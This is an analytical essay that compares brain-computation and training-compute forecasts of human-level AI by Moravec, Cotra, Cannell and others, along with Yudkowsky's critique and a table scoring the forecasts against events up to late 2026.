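If one forecaster thinks matching the brain takes 10^13 FLOP/s and another thinks it takes 10^19, their estimates differ by six orders of magnitude. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold every four years, their forecast dates will be 24 years apart, whatever the hardware costs today. Grace's full range, from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, covers 11.5 orders of magnitude, or 46 years at the same rate.

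A forecast can look more reliable than it is because the date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate. With a tenfold gain every four years, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by only four years, so a forecaster can be very unsure about the brain and still name a decade. But this assumes that the rate of improvement is known. Quintin Pope, commenting on lsusr's *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* (2021), thought that progress had slowed to a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years. At that rate, the same two forecasters' dates would be 60 to 96 years apart.

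The formula also leaves out software. If nobody knows what to run on the machine when it is built, AI will take longer to arrive, and none of these forecasters had a good way to estimate how much longer.

### Forecasts based on training: Cotra and Cannell

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to include part of that missing term by asking how much computation it would take to train a brain-like program. Earlier forecasters had mostly asked what hardware could run one. Her question suits machine learning better, because training produces software that nobody would know how to write by hand.

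Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, which she called biological anchors. The most extreme counted all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution. Nematodes, a group of tiny worms, accounted for so much of it that she could ignore every other animal. She then estimated how fast "effective" computation would grow, counting better algorithms as extra hardware. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Biological Anchors*.

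Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relied on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later version of the model, published by Tom Davidson in 2023. Crox compared Davidson's and Cotra's assumptions with measurements by the research group Epoch. Both forecasters were fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and Epoch's figure was 200%.

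Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. She relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then lowered this rate because she thought researchers could improve a narrow benchmark more easily than general intelligence. But Alexander explains that later research suggests progress is faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the easy improvements.

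Errors in a growth rate compound. After five years, algorithms that improve threefold a year will have improved about 65 times as much as algorithms that improve by 30% a year. Overall, Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch's figures imply 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

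Faster growth also makes the brain estimate less important. A spread of six orders of magnitude in the computation needed becomes a spread of 11 years in the forecast date at 3.6-fold growth a year, and less than six years at 10.7-fold, for as long as companies can keep up that pace. Alexander found that the argument over anchors had mattered little. With only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that can plan over hours or days, Cotra's date barely changes.

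None of this makes 2030 a successful forecast. The corrected model uses data up to 2025, so its agreement with what many people in the field believed by 2026 is to be expected, whether or not those people are right.

Cannell published a simpler model in 2022, in which a system's abilities depend on the total computation used to train it. He estimated this total at about 10^25 operations for a human brain by age 30. That is ten times the 10^24 FLOP implied by Carlsmith's central estimate, partly because Cannell allowed for the work graphics processors waste on idle synapses. He extrapolated the growth of training runs and expected AI to match people between 2026 and 2032, with a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

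His evidence was a ranking of 17 brains, parts of brains and AI programs, from a roundworm to GPT-3. More computation generally went with greater ability, but he chose the examples himself and judged many of the abilities without measuring them. He also listed the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They had performed 5 × 10^28 operations, 5,000 times his figure for a person, without learning anything. His rule therefore holds only for systems that already have a good way to learn, and finding one may be the main difficulty.

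The computation became available when Cannell predicted, or earlier. If the published estimate for Grok 4 is right, xAI trained it with about 50 times as much computation as Cannell estimated for a human brain.

### Are only the algorithms missing?

In 2021, the pseudonymous blogger lsusr argued that a computer as powerful as a brain might lack only the right program to do what a brain does. In lsusr's view, data was not the problem, because the internet held more of it than a person's genes and life experience combined. Hardware was not the problem either, though running existing algorithms on more hardware would not bring them to human level. Programmers could probably write the software too, since the brain's core learning algorithm might fit into a handful of scientific papers, but lsusr admitted that this last point was gut instinct.

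The remaining obstacle was theoretical, because nobody knew how mammalian brains work. lsusr thought it more likely than not that a startup could build a superintelligence on ordinary processors once somebody found out.

There is good evidence that better algorithms can substitute for a great deal of hardware. Cotra cited a study of programs that solve a standard set of planning problems. On the same computer, the solving time halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017, which made the software nearly 700,000 times as fast. A 1996 computer could have run the 2017 methods, so for two decades it could do far more than anyone knew how to make it do.

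But researchers usually have to find such methods by experiment, and they need hardware to run the experiments. Moravec observed that AI had tended to improve as fast as researchers got access to better machines. When ordinary computers reached about 10 million instructions a second, programs for reading printed text relied on rules people had written for the shapes of letters. After computers passed 100 million, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Dettmers made the same point about neural networks, where sound ideas from the 1990s remained impractical until researchers had graphics processors to run them on.

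Cannell went further and said that ideas are easy to come up with but the hardware to test them is expensive. To find out whether a change improves a large model, a researcher has to train one, which he compared to writing software when each test takes months. This seems to describe the past six years better than a search for one missing theory does. Algorithms improved quickly while companies were buying enormous amounts of hardware. That timing doesn't prove that the hardware caused the improvement, because the companies were also hiring many more researchers.

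Donald Hobson, another of lsusr's readers, replied that old algorithms on new hardware and new algorithms on old hardware might both lead to superintelligence, and that something like GPT-3 a hundred times over might possibly be enough. Grok 4 was trained with about 1,700 times as much computation as GPT-3, and it is not a superintelligence. Still, AI has improved greatly since 2021 without a theory of the mammalian brain. The largest change in method that Alexander identifies began in about 2024, when companies started letting models do more computation before they answer, and it is much smaller than the disruptive discovery lsusr expected.

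### Can matching totals tell us a date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they understand about intelligence, and how much computing power they need at each level of understanding. Moravec had a graph of computing power but knew almost nothing about the other two factors, and ignorance of either would have been enough to ruin his forecast.

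Yudkowsky adds that brains and chips compute very differently. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can take only about 100 sequential steps in half a second, but it makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can imitate 1,000 parallel steps by doing them one after another, but 1,000 slow neurons can't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. He says a spreadsheet on a computer that takes 100 steps a second might need a billion processors to be usable, but that wouldn't mean spreadsheets inherently require so much computation.

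Synapses are also noisy, and by his account the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. He is therefore confident that people who really understood intelligence could build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain. The number needed would depend on what they understood, so nothing in particular has to happen when computers match the brain's total.

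Carlsmith responds with a more modest claim, that a brain-based estimate can show roughly how much computation would be enough. In the same way, counting the bricks in an existing bridge shows how many are enough to build another like it, though a better design might need far fewer. Cotra's defenders likewise said that her anchors were meant to bound what was plausible, not to predict a specific year. This reading is consistent with Yudkowsky's belief that a mind could run on less computation than a brain uses.

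The defence works for hardware, but an upper limit on the hardware needed doesn't set a latest date for AI, because people can have enough hardware and still lack a design. Training reduces this problem by using computation and data to find a design that nobody has to understand first. Cotra's anchors are therefore better evidence about dates than Moravec's were, provided that current training methods can produce all the abilities in question.

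So far those methods have kept working. Alexander judged in February 2026 that the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected to upset the calculation had not appeared. But Yudkowsky also expected AI well before Cotra's 2052, and that forecast now looks more accurate. He reasoned that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find something better first. His reasoning remains untested because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected.

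### The record to late 2026

| Forecast | Brain figure | Hardware forecast and result | AI forecast and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1988 | 10^9 bits | Almost enough already; right for memory | No date |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations a second | 2010; came sooner | About 2010; wrong |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions a second, 100 terabytes | $1,000 in the 2020s; right for arithmetic, wrong for fast memory | Before 2050; open |
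| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second | 2004 to 2024; right | By about 2033; open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 calculations a second | About 2020; right for large machines | About 2030; open |
| Dettmers, 2015 | Many orders of magnitude above Kurzweil's | Far off; depends on his brain figure | No singularity this century; open |
| Cotra, 2020 | Several totals for training | Price and spending about right | 50% by 2052; open, probably late |
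| Cannell, 2022 | 10^25 operations in training | Already passed | 75% by 2032; open |

The forecasts for around 2030 look much more reasonable than they did when Grace wrote. In May 2026 METR, which tests how long a task AI can manage, reported that Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. GPT-6 Astra has since reached human level on unfamiliar puzzle games. But today's systems still don't keep learning during use as people do. If the definition of human-level AI requires this, every forecast marked "open" could still fail.

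Grace pointed out that if hardware reached human level and nothing notable followed, that would rule out the idea that hardware was all that mattered. This has probably happened for hardware that can run a brain-like program. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure around 2005, and for years afterwards AI remained far from human level.

Training computation fits the history of AI better than hardware speed does. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations a second for the brain comes to 10^23 operations over 10^9 seconds (about 32 years), and OpenAI used about three times as many to train GPT-3 in 2020. Bostrom's high estimate comes to 10^26 over the same period, which Grok 4's training passed in 2025. If Moravec and Bostrom had counted training, their hardware dates would have moved from about 2005 and 2018 to about 2020 and 2025, the years in which AI systems became broadly useful. The comparison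 is made with hindsight, and the text a model trains on is a poor match for a person's experience, but it favours Cotra's and Cannell's choice to measure training computation.

Cannell's date now looks better than Cotra's, although his model was cruder. He did not separately estimate algorithmic progress, the part Cotra got most wrong. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2032, his forecast will have missed, though his odds implied a one in four chance of that.
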